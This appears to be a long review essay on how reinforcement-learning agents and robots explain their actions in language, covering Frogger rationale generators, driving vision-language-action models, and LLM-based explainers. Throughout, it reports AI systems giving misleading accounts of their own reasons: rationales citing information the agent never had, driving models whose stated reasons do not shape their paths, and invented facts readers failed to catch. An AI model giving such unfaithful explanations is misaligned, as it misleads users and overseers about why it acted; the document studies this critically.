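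A generated sentence can be right without matching the test sentence word for word, so a program found the most similar sentence the grammar could produce and counted a success if that sentence came from the same rule as the test sentence. Two simple alternatives to the network served as baselines, one that always used the most common rule and one that picked sentences at random.

| Obstacles on the map | Encoder-decoder | Most common rule | Random sentence |
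|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.78 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| 75% | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.00 |

The network clearly learned when to use each kind of sentence. But the accuracy in this table measures agreement with the grammar, and no agent took part in the test. The test moves came from the list of all possible moves, including ones a trained agent would never make, so the results would be the same for an agent that moved at random.

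In a second experiment, 53 people imagined that they lived inside a protective dome and depended on robots to fetch their food. They watched videos of three robots making identical moves across a redrawn Frogger board. One robot gave generated rationales, one announced its moves ("I will move right"), and one only displayed numbers for the value of its options. The robot with rationales received most of the first-place rankings, and the one with numbers received most of the last-place rankings. All the differences between the three were statistically significant.

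Participants liked the first robot partly because they could "get into" its mind, as one put it. Another compared it to a friend, though a few thought it talked too much. Neither of the other robots gave a reason in words, so the study shows that people prefer a reason to none. It didn't test whether they prefer a human-sounding reason to a plain one, such as "the path is icy". Since the sentences didn't depend on how the robots chose their moves, participants would have had the same feeling of insight whatever policy the robots followed.

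### Reasons the agent could not have had

The 2019 study did not use the grammar. Sixty people played a version of Frogger that paused for ten seconds after each move so they could explain it into a microphone. Software transcribed their words, and the players could correct each transcript and review them all at the end. Ehsan and colleagues trained the network directly on the resulting set of more than 2,000 explained actions. Its explanations sound much more like speech, but they also contain mistakes. One expresses the frog's worry that "the law" will drift off the screen, where "law" must be a mistake for "log".

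The researchers built two versions of the generator. The first received only a 7×7 window of the board around the frog, which they had found was enough for a Q-learning agent to play Frogger well. The second received the whole board, with a fifth of the cells blanked out at random during training to keep it from learning accidental patterns. For one move to the right, the first generator's explanation mentioned the nearby cars. The second generator's explanation was that a more central position leaves more time to react to cars from either side.

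To check that the sentences made sense, 128 people in two groups watched five moves, each with three rationales: the best human remark the researchers could find for that move, a generated one, and a random remark from the collection. Participants rated how confident each rationale made them in the character, how human-like it was, how well it justified the action and how much it helped them understand the action. Both generators did better than the random remarks on all four scales and worse than the best human ones. The researchers admit that random remarks are a low standard, but the result shows that the generated sentences weren't nonsense.

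Another 65 people then compared the two generators directly. The tallies cover 63 of them:

| Which style would you prefer? | 7×7 window | Whole board |
|---|---|---|
| For confidence in the agent's ability | 15 | 48 |
| From a robot that has made a mistake | 17 | 46 |
| From a robot that has done something unexpected | 18 | 45 |

Participants liked the whole-board sentences because they seemed to show planning and awareness of the wider situation. But that generator could mention cars and logs outside the window, which the Q-learning agent would never have received, so they couldn't have been the agent's reason for moving. Ehsan and Riedl (2020) acknowledge in *Human-centered Explainable AI* that the window version reflects what the agent considers, and that they expected the whole-board version to use information the algorithm leaves out. Participants therefore had more confidence in the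 whole-board version partly because its sentences credited the agent with foresight it couldn't have had.

Restricting the generator to the window removes this error, but only ensures that the sentence and the move are based on the same information. The delivery robot and a generator trained on couriers' remarks could both have the ice and the orange lamp in their input. The robot would respond to the lamp, but the generator would still mention the ice because couriers do. Training on more recordings would make the generator sound more like a courier, but wouldn't make its explanations reflect the robot's reasons more accurately.

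The moves in the 2019 videos came from human players, not the agent, and the researchers fed them into the generators to obtain the rationales. A generator trained on people's remarks about their own moves should do best on human moves. The 2017 study notes that reinforcement-learning algorithms don't learn to play Frogger as people do, so the generator's sentences may fit an agent's moves less well, especially the strange ones that people most want explained.

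Ehsan and colleagues answer much of this by defining a rationale as an explanation that need not reveal the true decision process. In both studies, they recommend adding other kinds of explanation where people need something deeper or more technical. This is reasonable if the listener only wants reassurance that the robot isn't behaving senselessly.

It is less convincing for mistakes and unexpected behaviour, where people want to act on what they hear. One participant preferred the whole-board sentences because they would let someone fix a problem in the robot's reasoning. Suppose the orange lamp gets stuck on, and the delivery robot takes the long way all summer. An engineer given the rationale "it looked slippery" would inspect a dry path instead of the lamp. In 2017, the researchers also planned to add errors to the sentences deliberately to find out how inaccurate they could become before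 people lost confidence. If people tolerated many errors, that would be worrying, because their confidence would then be a poor guide to whether the explanation was right.

### Tying the words to the policy

One way to narrow the gap is to give the generator access to the network that makes the decisions. In *Verbal Explanations for Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2019) generate descriptions and explanations of agents that play Atari games, using attention on extracted features instead of the raw contents of the board. If those features come from the agent's own network, the explanation can't include anything the network didn't encode, but it can still include something that had no effect on the agent's action.

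*Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles* (2018) distinguishes rationalizations, which depend only on what the car's controller did, from "introspective" explanations, which also draw on how the controller did it. The controller produces an attention map that weights each region of the camera image by how much that region may influence the driving. A second network then writes the explanation, for example that the car slows down because of a stop light ahead.

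There are two ways to align this second network with the controller. Under strong alignment, it uses the controller's attention map. Under weak alignment, it has its own map, and training penalises any difference between the two. *A Survey of Explainable AI* (2023) identifies the penalty as the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of weights is from another:

$$D=\sum_i a_i\,\log\frac{a_i}{b_i}$$

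where *a*ᵢ is the controller's weight for region *i* and *b*ᵢ is the explainer's. If the delivery robot's network puts 0.9 of its attention on the lamp and 0.1 on the path, and the explainer does the reverse, the penalty is about 1.76. It falls to zero when the two maps agree.

Alignment solves only half of the problem with the lamp. The explainer would now take its information mostly from the lamp, but it would still learn its words from human explanations. If people had written "because the path is icy" about every scene in which the lamp was lit, the explainer would learn to translate a lit lamp into those words. According to the 2018 study, the attention map also shows only regions that could have influenced the controller.

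*State2Explanation* (Das, Chernova and Kim, 2023) instead links the words to the agent's training. Its explanations consist of "concepts", which must be part of how humans understand the task, relate to its goal and apply to many situations. Capturing the queen in chess is a concept in this sense, unlike a higher Q-value. For Connect 4, in which two players drop pieces into a grid and try to line up four, the concepts include blocking the opponent's win and controlling the centre.

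One network turns the board before and after a move into a list of numbers, and another does the same for each possible explanation. Training adjusts both networks to reduce

$$(\lVert s-e\rVert-y)^2$$

where *s* and *e* are the two lists, and *y* is 0 if the explanation fits the move and 1 if it doesn't. Fitting pairs end up close together and the others about one unit apart. To explain a new move, the software picks the explanation closest to it. It chose the right one about 88% of the time in Connect 4 and almost always in Lunar Lander, the spacecraft-landing task. As in the first Frogger study, the right answer came from rules, which the researchers had written to detect each concept in the state of the game.

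Unusually, the same software also helps train the agent, which receives an extra reward whenever the software finds a concept in one of its moves. With these rewards, a Connect 4 agent needed about 200,000 fewer training steps to reach a similar win rate. The explanations therefore mention things the agent was actually rewarded for, which isn't guaranteed for the Frogger rationales. But the software describes what a move achieves, regardless of who made it or why, so it would also explain a beginner's accidental block with "because it blocks an opponent's win".

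Das and colleagues also tested whether the explanations improved people's own play. In Connect 4, 75 people played three scored games, watched the agent with one of four kinds of explanation or none, and played three more. Those who read the concept explanations improved significantly more than those who saw only the agent's moves, its announcements or its Q-values. In Lunar Lander, with 105 people, the full explanations didn't help significantly, but shortened ones did. The researchers shortened them by removing less urgent concepts and merging repetitive steps into one sentence, such as an instruction to alternate the left and right engines for the next four steps. These are good results for teaching a game, but they don't show that people understood why the agent made its moves.

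### Policies that put the words first

All these generators write about an action that a separate network has already chosen. The alternative is to train one system to produce both the words and the action, in the hope that the action will depend on the words.

Hu and Clune (2023), in *Thought Cloning*, divide the agent into two parts. The first writes a "thought", such as "open red door to explore", and the second chooses an action based on the thought, the task and what the agent has observed. The agent learns by imitation from demonstrations that contain both thoughts and actions. Training minimises

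$$-\sum_t\Bigl[\alpha\log\pi_{\text{thought}}(h_t\mid\ldots)+\log\pi_{\text{action}}(a_t\mid\ldots,h_t)\Bigr]$$

where *h*ₜ and *a*ₜ are the demonstrator's thought and action at step *t*, and *α*, here 2, sets how much the thoughts count. The first term rewards thinking like the demonstrator, and the second rewards acting like the demonstrator, given the thought.

The demonstrator was a rule-based program that solves tasks in a grid of rooms, doors, keys and boxes. Hu and Clune translated its internal plans into English "thoughts" to obtain a million demonstrations. These thoughts have an advantage over the Frogger players' remarks because they describe the plans that produced the actions, apart from some noise the researchers added on purpose.

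The trained agent was more successful than one that had learned only from the actions, especially on unusually hard tasks. When it did something other than move around, the action almost always appeared in its thoughts first. As a safety measure, Hu and Clune stopped the agent whenever a thought mentioned something forbidden, such as picking up a ball. This prevented nearly all forbidden actions.

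Replacing the agent's thoughts with correct ones from the rule-based program let it solve almost all of even the hardest tasks, so the thoughts do affect what it does. This is better evidence than a match between its announced thoughts and its actions, because both could come from the same observation. However, the second part of the agent also receives the observation and could learn to rely on that instead. The thoughts are plans more than explanations, since "open red door to explore" doesn't explain why the agent passed by the blue one.

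Hu and Clune ultimately want to train agents on videos of people talking while they work. Those videos would have the same weakness as the Frogger data, and Hu and Clune list "false yet persuasive rationalizations" among the human flaws an agent could pick up.

Wulff, Maharjan and colleagues (2025), in *Joint Action Language Modelling for Transparent Policy Execution*, use one model to describe a robot arm's next step and specify the movement in a single output. To do this, they add symbols for movements to the vocabulary of a model that handles images and text. With suitable earlier training, the model's movements matched the demonstrations better when it also wrote descriptions. The cosine similarity between its movements and the demonstrated ones, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for no relation, rose from 0.01 to a still low 0.16.

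Wulff and colleagues also varied whether the model produced the description before or after the movements. The movements were slightly closer to the demonstrations when the description came after. A later description can't have influenced the movements, so any benefit in that version must come from learning the two tasks together. The descriptions cover what the arm will do, but people have to infer why, and the researchers point out that the descriptions aren't guaranteed to match the movements.

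### Cars that state their reasons

As of 2026, many experimental driving systems write out reasons before they act. These vision-language-action models take in camera images and text and produce both text and movements. Developers usually train them first on human demonstrations and then by reinforcement learning. A typical output is "Nudge right due to the stopped truck blocking the left side", followed by the path for the next few seconds. This looks like an ideal answer to the bystander's question, as long as the path is actually related to the stated reason.

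There is good reason to doubt that a driving model's written explanation always affects the path it chooses. According to *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), some models produce their text and path from the same visual features, and the path doesn't explicitly depend on the text. Writing long explanations is also too slow for real-time driving, so developers have a reason to skip them.

In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) tested four models by editing the text each model wrote before it planned its path. They deleted the text, replaced it with meaningless symbols, or changed the decision, for example from "nudge left" to "nudge right". They subtracted the effect of a paraphrase to account for the model's sensitivity to wording, then compared the remaining effect with how much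 the path changed when they blanked out the cameras.

They also checked whether each model's path went in the direction that its own, unedited text had announced. The results for three of the models on the same set of driving scenes are:

| Model | Path goes in the announced direction | Effect of deleting the text | Effect of rewriting the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 66 of 74 | 26% | 10% |
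| Alpamayo-R1 | 59 of 121 | 7% | 15% |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 71 of 155 | under 1% | 19% |

The last two columns give the change in the path as a share of the change caused by blanking out the cameras. AutoVLA's path usually matches the action it states, and did so in 187 of 202 cases on a second set of scenes. But the path changes more when the text is removed than when it is replaced with text of the opposite meaning. Alpamayo-1.5's path changes most when the meaning changes, yet its stated actions predict the direction no better than a coin toss. A model's words can therefore match its actions without influencing them, or the reverse.

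AutoVLA also receives a driving instruction, which could produce both the announcement and the path. The Alpamayo models may have scored low partly because Manalu and colleagues measured direction by where the path ends. Many of these models' announcements concern small shifts within a lane, and on a road that bends to the right, a car that nudges left can still end up further to the right. This probably can't explain all of the low scores, because the researchers also found scenes in which the text changed and the path stayed almost the same.

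The researchers also edited the camera images to remove an object that the text had cited. The models' new text no longer mentioned the object, so their stated reasons do depend on what is in front of the car. But the new path didn't always match the new decision. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) masked parts of the input and found that the paths depended mainly on the images and the car's recent motion. It calls the written reasons "functionally decorative".

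Some of the trouble may start with the training data. Developers often have another model write reasons for recorded drives, and that model may be given the path the driver took. In *Deferred Exposure of Future Trajectories for Verifiable Reasoning in Autonomous Driving VLMs* (2026), human raters found that reasons written with the path known were less faithful to the causes in the scene than reasons produced by planning from the scene itself, and more often contained serious fabrications. Someone who knows the outcome only has to find something that justifies it. The Frogger generators' input also always included the move they had to explain.

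### Training for agreement

If a model's words and actions don't agree by themselves, developers can reward agreement. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, compared 200 outputs from Alpamayo models before and after reinforcement learning. The later model often planned better paths even where its stated reasons had not improved or had become worse. They then trained a critic called Pinocchio, which checks whether the description fits the scene, the justification follows from the description, the decision follows from the justification, and the path carries out both the decision and the justification. A driving model earns more reward if its output passes these checks.

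After training, 61% of the model's outputs were fully consistent, compared with 43% for a model rewarded only for accurate paths, but the trained model's paths were about 4% less accurate than the other model's. Gemini, Google's model, had labelled the critic's training data and judged the final outputs, so part of the gain may reflect Gemini's standards. However, Gemini's judgments matched those of the majority of human judges in most cases.

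Foutter and colleagues also added dangers such as fires and falling cyclists to 66 scenes. One model wrote that it should slow down and then sped up. The model trained with Pinocchio recognised the danger and responded to it for the stated reason in 7.6% of the scenes, against 4.6% for Alpamayo-1.5, a difference of about two scenes. As Foutter and colleagues acknowledge, even perfect consistency would not show that the text determined the path, because a model could choose its path without using the text and write a matching justification.

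*Do What You Say* (2025) changes the action to fit the words. The robot states a plan, samples many possible action sequences, and carries out the one that best fulfils the plan. *MolmoAct* (2025) avoids some of the vagueness of words by having a robot draw its planned path on the camera image. People can compare the path directly with the movement, but the path doesn't show why the robot chose it.

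If the delivery robot chose its actions this way, a bystander who heard "I'll take the long way because the path is icy" could rely on the stated route, because the robot would have chosen its movements to match it. The stated reason could still be wrong, because the lamp could have caused the robot to plan that route.

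## Explaining with a large language model

A bystander may ask about the delivery robot, "What's wrong with the canal path?" or "Is it lost?" Hayes and Shah's software has no template for either question, and the Frogger generators, which learned from players' remarks, don't accept questions. A large language model, trained on an enormous amount of text to produce plausible text, can respond to either question in ordinary sentences, without templates or a large collection of human explanations for the task. It can also use general knowledge, such as the fact that people slip on ice, which an engineer would otherwise have to build into a causal graph.

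The same general knowledge makes the answers risky. A language model that receives only the weather and the robot's route can produce a reason for taking the long way that would fit any sensible robot. To explain this robot's choice, the model needs evidence about this robot in particular. Designers also have to decide whether to use the language model only for the wording, or also for choosing the method or judging what the agent is trying to do.

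### A readable copy of the policy

*Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) supplies the evidence by copying the agent's policy into a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests on the state that ends in an action. A tree trained only on a log would be unreliable, because its first mistake could lead to a situation missing from the log. The delivery robot never takes the canal path on ice, so if the tree wrongly sent it there, the log would have no example of what to do next.

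They therefore use DAgger, a standard algorithm for learning by imitation. It trains a first tree on the agent's behaviour, lets that tree act, and records the states it reaches. It then looks up what the agent would have done in those states, adds these examples to the data, trains a new tree, and repeats the process. The aim is to find the tree that disagrees least with the agent:

$$\hat\pi=\arg\min_{\pi\in\Pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{s,a}\bigl[\mathcal{L}(s,a,\pi)\bigr]$$

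Here Π is the set of possible trees, 𝓛 is the penalty when a tree *π* doesn't choose the agent's action *a* in state *s*, and 𝔼 is the average over the collected states. DAgger needs the agent's action in states the agent may never have visited, so someone must be able to run the policy, although Zhang and colleagues describe the method as needing only observed states and actions. The first version of the method, in *Explaining Agent Behavior with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023), trained the tree only on recorded runs.

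To explain an action, the software follows the tree from the first test to the action and turns each test result into a phrase. For the delivery robot, this path through the tree might be a single line, "the path is icy". The main experiments use a search-and-rescue task with 20 rooms, in which an engineer clears rubble and a medic treats victims, some of them hidden under the rubble. One path in this task has 32 lines, mostly facts such as which rooms the engineer is not in.

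The language model receives a description of the task, a note on what the path means, three worked examples by a human expert, and the path and action to explain. In the worked example for the 32-line path, the expert picks out one line and explains that the engineer is moving east because a room further east contains rubble. The language model has to select what matters in the same way. It also has to infer the action's purpose, because the path lists conditions but not goals.

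### When two strategies make the same move

To check the explanations, Zhang and colleagues needed agents whose reasons they already knew, so they wrote the agents' rules by hand. The "Rescue" agents clear rubble and treat victims as soon as they find them. The "Search" agents explore every room first. The "Fixed" agents ignore everything and follow a set route.

The most informative test used ambiguous states, in which Search and Rescue agents make the same move now but different moves next. GPT-4 explained 20 such states for each of the two strategies, and a human expert judged whether each explanation identified the right one. GPT-4 received either the path, a sample of the agent's recorded states and actions, or no evidence about the agent's behaviour. The results, with those for the Fixed agents added, were:

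| Agents | Path | Recorded states and actions | No evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue, ambiguous states | 90% correct | 60% | 70% |
| Search, ambiguous states | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Fixed | 80% | 5% | 0% |

Without the path, GPT-4 tended to describe the agents as rescuers, presumably because rescuing is the obvious thing to do in a rescue task. This description was often right for the Rescue agents but always wrong for the Search agents. Including the path corrected the error because a Search agent's path mostly tests whether rooms have been explored, which suggests that the agent is ignoring the rubble for now.

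*Understanding Your Agent* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) reports the same figures for ambiguous states, so they describe GPT-4 as it was in 2023. The 0% also has causes besides the missing path. GPT-4 received the path in words but the recorded states as rows of ones and zeros, because a single state in words took about 1,200 tokens (pieces of words) and the prompt had limited room. The published prompt for the path also includes a warning that the agent may not act optimally, while the one for recorded states in this task does not. A current model given a long record of states in plain words might do much better.

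Even with the path, GPT-4 identified a Search agent's exact goal, such as the room it was heading for, in only 35% of the ambiguous states. When a Rescue agent was about to complete a goal, GPT-4 predicted its next move correctly in 40% of cases with the path and 75% with the recorded states. Accuracy was lower with the path because it contains only the tests that matter for the current move. With the recorded states, GPT-4 predicted 65% of the Fixed agents' next moves but never identified the reason for them, so a correct prediction is weak evidence that the explanation is right.

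Hand-written agents probably make the method look better than trained ones would. Their rules are already a list of conditions, which suits a decision tree, while a trained network may not follow any strategy that has a name. The trees' predictions matched the agents' actions 83–100% of the time in search and rescue, but only 78% in the video game Pac-Man and 75% in a task about finding a red ball. The system gives an explanation only when the tree's prediction matches the agent's action. This avoids explaining an action the agent didn't take, but it leaves about a fifth of the moves in Pac-Man unexplained. People may well most want to ask about the moves that a simple tree can't reproduce.

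Users can also ask follow-up questions, including contrastive ones. In a sample conversation from the first version, a user asks why the medic did not consider a victim in one room. GPT-4 answers that the decision path doesn't mention the victim, so either the observation missed the victim or the medic didn't take the victim into account. This inference is unreliable because a tree leaves out any test that another test makes redundant. If the orange lamp is lit exactly when the path is icy, the delivery robot's tree needs to test only one of them. If it tests the ice, the bystander would conclude that the robot ignores the lamp, when it actually ignores the ice.

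### Invented facts and the people who read them

Language models sometimes present false information as fact, which researchers call hallucination. In the 2023 search-and-rescue tests, Zhang and colleagues found invented facts or reasoning in 0–15% of GPT-4's explanations when it had the path, depending on the kind of state, and in 12–60% when it had no evidence. For the Fixed agents, the rates were 5% with the path, 57% with recorded states and 30% with no evidence. GPT-4 couldn't interpret the recorded states, and it hallucinated less without any evidence, apparently because it then made more cautious claims.

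The 2025 paper reports a study with 29 participants, mainly university students, on whether the explanations help people. Participants watched an agent, predicted its next move, read an explanation and predicted again. The explanation came from GPT-4 given the path, GPT-4 given recorded states, a template that listed the path line by line, or a human expert.

Participants predicted significantly better with the path-based explanations than with the template, the explanations from recorded states or no explanation. The odds of a correct prediction were between 4 and 18 times higher, although the paper's main text and appendix are inconsistent about which figure belongs to which comparison. The template contained the same facts as the path-based explanations, so the language model's selection and interpretation seem to have helped.

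The path-based explanations and the expert's did not differ significantly in accuracy. But the two led to different results in only 16 cases, and the reported p-value corresponds to a split of 10 to 6. A study of this size could easily have missed a moderate advantage for either.

Participants did not reliably prefer the explanations that helped them most. They preferred the expert's explanations to the path-based ones, although the path-based ones were not significantly less helpful for prediction. They had no significant preference between explanations based on the path and those based on recorded states, although the path-based ones helped them more. In interviews, some said they accepted an explanation that didn't fit the agent's strategy because it could have been right for a different agent. In an earlier study, 40 people preferred the path-based explanations to those based on recorded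 states but showed no preference for the expert's over the path-based ones, so these preferences don't seem very stable.

Participants also marked anything in an explanation that they thought was false, but their marks weren't significantly related to which facts were invented. Zhang and colleagues conclude that people can't reliably detect hallucinations. There are too few data to establish this, since the margin of error includes both no ability and considerable ability. But in the study of 40 people, half of the explanations from recorded states contained something invented, and this made no significant difference to people's choices, so a designer can't count on readers to catch the errors.

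Follow-up questions might help people find mistakes in their own understanding. In a 2023 study, ten people could chat with GPT-4 about its explanations of an agent's behavior. They found this useful when the agent was searching, but not when it was rescuing. Like GPT-4, they had expected the agent to rescue, so they had questions only when it did something else.

### Letting the model choose the method

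In Kim and colleagues' TalkToAgent, the language model chooses a tool that calculates an answer, then puts the result into words, so it doesn't have to infer the reason for an action from a list of conditions. They demonstrated it on a standard control problem with four connected water tanks. The agent sets the voltages of two pumps to keep the lower two tanks at target levels, and each adjustment for one tank also disturbs the other.

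GPT-4.1 plays five roles, each with its own instructions. A coordinator reads the question and chooses a tool, and an explainer describes the tool's results. If the tool needs new code, a coder writes it, an evaluator checks that it does what the user asked, and a debugger tells the coder how to fix any errors.

There are tools for three types of question. For questions about what influenced an action, DeepSHAP works back through the policy network to estimate how much each input contributed. For questions about what the agent expects, a simulation shows the future rewards by time and by part of the reward function, which the coder rewrites to return each part separately. For questions about an alternative, the system simulates the foil and compares the results.

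The user can describe the foil in three ways. It can be a particular action that lasts for a given period, such as setting the first pump to 2.5 volts. It can be a different controller, such as a simple on-off switch, for which the coder writes a program. Or it can be a style of behaviour, such as "more conservative", which the system translates into a number *α* in the formula

$$a_t^{\text{new}}=a_{t-1}^{\text{new}}+\alpha\,\bigl(a_t-a_{t-1}^{\text{new}}\bigr)$$

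where *a*ₜ is the agent's action at step *t* and *a*ₜⁿᵉʷ is the foil's. An *α* below 1 makes the foil respond more slowly than the agent. For example, if the agent raises a pump from 2 to 4 volts at once, a foil with an *α* of 0.3 goes to 2.6, then 3.02, then 3.31. An *α* above 1 gives an "aggressive" foil that overshoots. This defines "conservative" as slow to change, but an operator who is worried about a flood might mean lower water levels. The simulation would then answer a question the operator hadn't asked.

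In one example, the level in the first tank briefly moves the wrong way after its target changes, and the user asks about a foil, the opposite of what the agent did. In simulation, this corrects the first tank immediately but causes a larger wrong-way movement in the second, making control worse overall.

Kim and colleagues report that GPT-4.1 chose the right type of tool for 96.7% of questions, though their detailed results are 97.5% with a few labelled examples in the prompt and 96.6% without. They generated the 90 test questions themselves to fit five categories, so nearly every question had one correct choice. An operator's questions might fit several categories or none. Most errors were on requests such as "keep the same action", which more than one tool could have handled. Even the smallest version of GPT-4.1 scored 85–89%, which suggests that the sorting was fairly easy.

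The figure also doesn't measure what happens after the question reaches the right tool, when the explainer can still misread a graph or add a motive that the results don't support. Kim and colleagues judged sample explanations accurate, but they didn't score them systematically or test them with users. They tested the coder on ten requests for new controllers, with up to ten attempts each. The debugger made failures rarer, because without it the coder often repeated the same error.

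### Letting the model run experiments

*Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* gives the language model more freedom. In its method, AXIS, the model investigates a traffic scene by sending commands to a driving simulator. It can add or remove a vehicle, make one perform a different manoeuvre, or look up what one was doing at a particular time.

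Suppose a user asks why a self-driving car moved to the left lane. The language model chooses a command that alters the scene, and the simulator runs the altered scene and returns the vehicles' movements and the car's rewards. To make the movements readable, the software translates steering and acceleration into named manoeuvres, such as "change lanes". The model then drafts an explanation and decides whether to try another command. After at most ten rounds, it writes a final explanation based on all the results.

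In one scene, DeepSeek-R1 explained that the car changed lanes to avoid another vehicle, and it cited a simulation in which removing that vehicle made the lane change unnecessary. DeepSeek-V3 also reported that under the foil, staying in its lane, the car would have had to slow down significantly. A user who hears both learns what prompted the lane change and what it achieved.

The researchers tested five language models on ten scenes with up to three questions each. Another model, Claude 3.5, rated how correct each explanation was from 1 to 5 by comparing it with an expert's. It also used the explanations to predict the car's goal and next action from four options. In this table, the first number is for the model without the simulator and the second is for AXIS:

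| Model | Correctness | Goal predicted | Next action predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.00 → 3.23 | 59% → 73% | 59% → 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.64 → 3.18 | 50% → 73% | 59% → 45% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.14 → 3.59 | 45% → 64% | 27% → 64% |
| o4-mini | 3.59 → 4.23 | 55% → 68% | 59% → 55% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.73 → 4.00 | 50% → 50% | 59% → 50% |

(The paper's text gives the fourth model as o1.) Correctness rose for every model, but the comparison favours AXIS because it produces an explanation in each round and the researchers reported the one with the best combination of correctness and preference scores from Claude. The gains in goal prediction are better evidence because goal-prediction scores weren't used in that selection, but most gains amount to only a few questions. Claude predicted the next action slightly less accurately with the two DeepSeek models' AXIS explanations than with no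 explanation (53%).

Claude's preference scores fell for three of the five models. Claude often gave lower scores to explanations that left out exact times and distances, though human readers might not mind the omission. No people took part, so the results don't show whether AXIS helps passengers.

The simulator prevents the model from making up the result of an experiment it has run, but the model still chooses which experiments to run. DeepSeek-V3 sometimes failed to use the commands that remove a vehicle or change its manoeuvre, and it had the lowest correctness score. In later rounds, Llama sometimes removed a vehicle it hadn't considered before and based its new explanation only on that result. The cars in these scenes used planning algorithms, as in the tests of CEMA, so AXIS has not yet shown the same results for a policy learned by reinforcement learning.

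### Describing a whole policy

The gardener who wants to know the robot's habits needs a summary of its behavior rather than an answer about one trip. *SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025) produces such a summary by turning 50 complete runs of an agent into text and asking GPT-4-turbo to describe the patterns. A rule-based captioning program translates each observation and action into words, so the language model doesn't have to interpret rows of numbers.

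The language model writes ten summaries, and a second model turns each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The software calculates the average of the ten lists and picks the summary whose list is fifth closest to that average. The closest summaries tend to be too general, and the furthest contain details that apply to only a few situations.

Unlike Zhang's agents, six of the seven agents in the tests were trained with reinforcement learning. They solved small grid tasks, such as finding a key and unlocking a door. The seventh acted at random, and GPT-4-turbo's summary of it described "unstructured behavior" and repeated, unnecessary actions. The model's summaries therefore didn't always attribute a sensible strategy to the agent, at least when the model was given plenty of evidence in words.

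Six graduate students who work on reinforcement learning watched about two minutes of video of the trained agents and wrote their own summaries. GPT-4-turbo's summaries covered 81% of the students' points on average, with half credit for partial matches. The students also confirmed 82% of the points in GPT-4-turbo's summaries. The remaining points may still be true, because GPT-4-turbo had read far more runs than the students had seen. But every student rejected the claim that an agent "frequently checks for walls". A record of movements can show that an agent avoids walls, but not that it checks for them.

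In a study with 192 people, 75.5% preferred the written summary to a video of selected moments. But when participants had to identify the agent that a summary described, text and video did not differ significantly for any of the three agents. One participant believed the text had revealed the "strategies and code that the agent is using", although it described only the agent's behaviour.

*From Actions to Words* (Admoni, Hallak and colleagues), the version of the work published in 2026, reports that the method also works in longer tasks with more varied content, without extra training of the language model.

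### Training the explainer

These systems all use a language model without training it further. *Translate Policy to Language* (Yang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) instead trains one to explain a particular policy. The explainer, based on the small model Llama-3.1-8B, receives what led up to a decision but not the decision itself. It earns a reward if another reader can infer the agent's action from its explanation.

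Hiding the action prevents the explainer from simply repeating it. It also prevents the explainer from justifying a known outcome, which made the written reasons for recorded drives less faithful. But the explainer then has to predict what the policy will do, and when it predicts wrongly, it explains an action the agent didn't take. A user who knows the agent's action can at least see that such an explanation has failed.

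The explainer earns part of its reward after each sentence:

$$r_i=p(a\mid c,y_1,\ldots,y_i)-p(a\mid c,y_1,\ldots,y_{i-1})$$

Here *c* is the context, *y*₁ to *y*ᵢ are the sentences so far, and *p* is the probability that the reader assigns to the agent's true action *a*. Suppose a reader initially assigns a probability of 0.5 to each of the delivery robot's two routes. If "The path is icy" raises the probability of the long way to 0.9, the reward for that sentence is 0.4. If "The robot is carrying a parcel" then leaves the probability at 0.9, the reward for that sentence is 0. The reward therefore favours facts that distinguish the action from its alternatives, as a contrastive explanation should.

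During training, the readers are three language models, whose judgements may differ from a person's. Yang and colleagues therefore train another model to generate a range of reader judgements and use its average as the reward. They prove that its distance from the range of human judgements is at most

$$\varepsilon+L\sqrt{|A|}\;|\sigma-\sigma_r|$$

where *ε* is the error in fitting the readers' judgements, *L* is how much the model can magnify differences, and |*A*| is the number of possible actions. The last part disappears if *σ*, the assumed amount of noise in the readers' judgements, equals the true amount, *σ*ᵣ. This version of the proof treats the readers' errors as random. That is doubtful for language models that share an expectation of how a sensible agent behaves, since they would all tend to make the same mistake.

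In small StarCraft battles, GPT-4o correctly inferred the agents' decisions 76.4% of the time from the trained model's explanations, compared with 64.0% when the explainer had trained directly on the readers' judgements and 45.5% with explanations from o3-mini, which had no special training. Accuracy with the trained model's explanations fell only to 74.3% when any direct mention of the decision was hidden, so most of them did more than state the decision. The reported comparison with human readers used maths questions, so it doesn't show whether people could predict an agent's decisions from these explanations.

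### What to leave to the language model

The orange lamp is a hard test for all of these designs. Suppose again that the robot's network responds to the lamp and ignores the ice. Whether a user would find out depends on what evidence the language model receives and what it has to decide for itself:

| Method | What the language model decides | Could it reveal the lamp? |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | What the agent is trying to do | Only if the tree happens to test the lamp |
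| Admoni and colleagues | Which patterns matter | It could mention the lamp, but not separate it from the ice |
| Kim and colleagues | Which tool to use, and how to word the result | Yes, if the lamp is an input to the network |
| AXIS | Which experiments to run | Only with a command to switch off the lamp, and if the model uses it |
| Yang and colleagues | The whole explanation | Unlikely, because "icy" earns as much reward as "the lamp is on" |

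TalkToAgent does best here because DeepSHAP examines the policy network itself, so the language model only has to report the result. But the explainer is also instructed to relate each result to how the system works, and it might turn "the lamp had the most influence" into "the robot was avoiding the ice". An ordinary program could catch this by comparing the features named in the sentence with those in the tool's output. No similar check exists for an intention that the language model has inferred. The agent's later behaviour may contradict that intention, but too late for a reader who needs the explanation now.

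Some designs leave less room for such errors. Terra and colleagues use a language model only to parse the question. *End-to-end Neuro-symbolic Reinforcement Learning With Textual Explanations* trains an agent whose policy already consists of readable symbolic rules, and prompts GPT-4 to put those rules into words. GPT-4 therefore works from the agent's own rules rather than from a surrogate that could differ from them. But the engineer has to build the agent this way from the start, and GPT-4 could still explain a rule about the lamp as a rule about ice.

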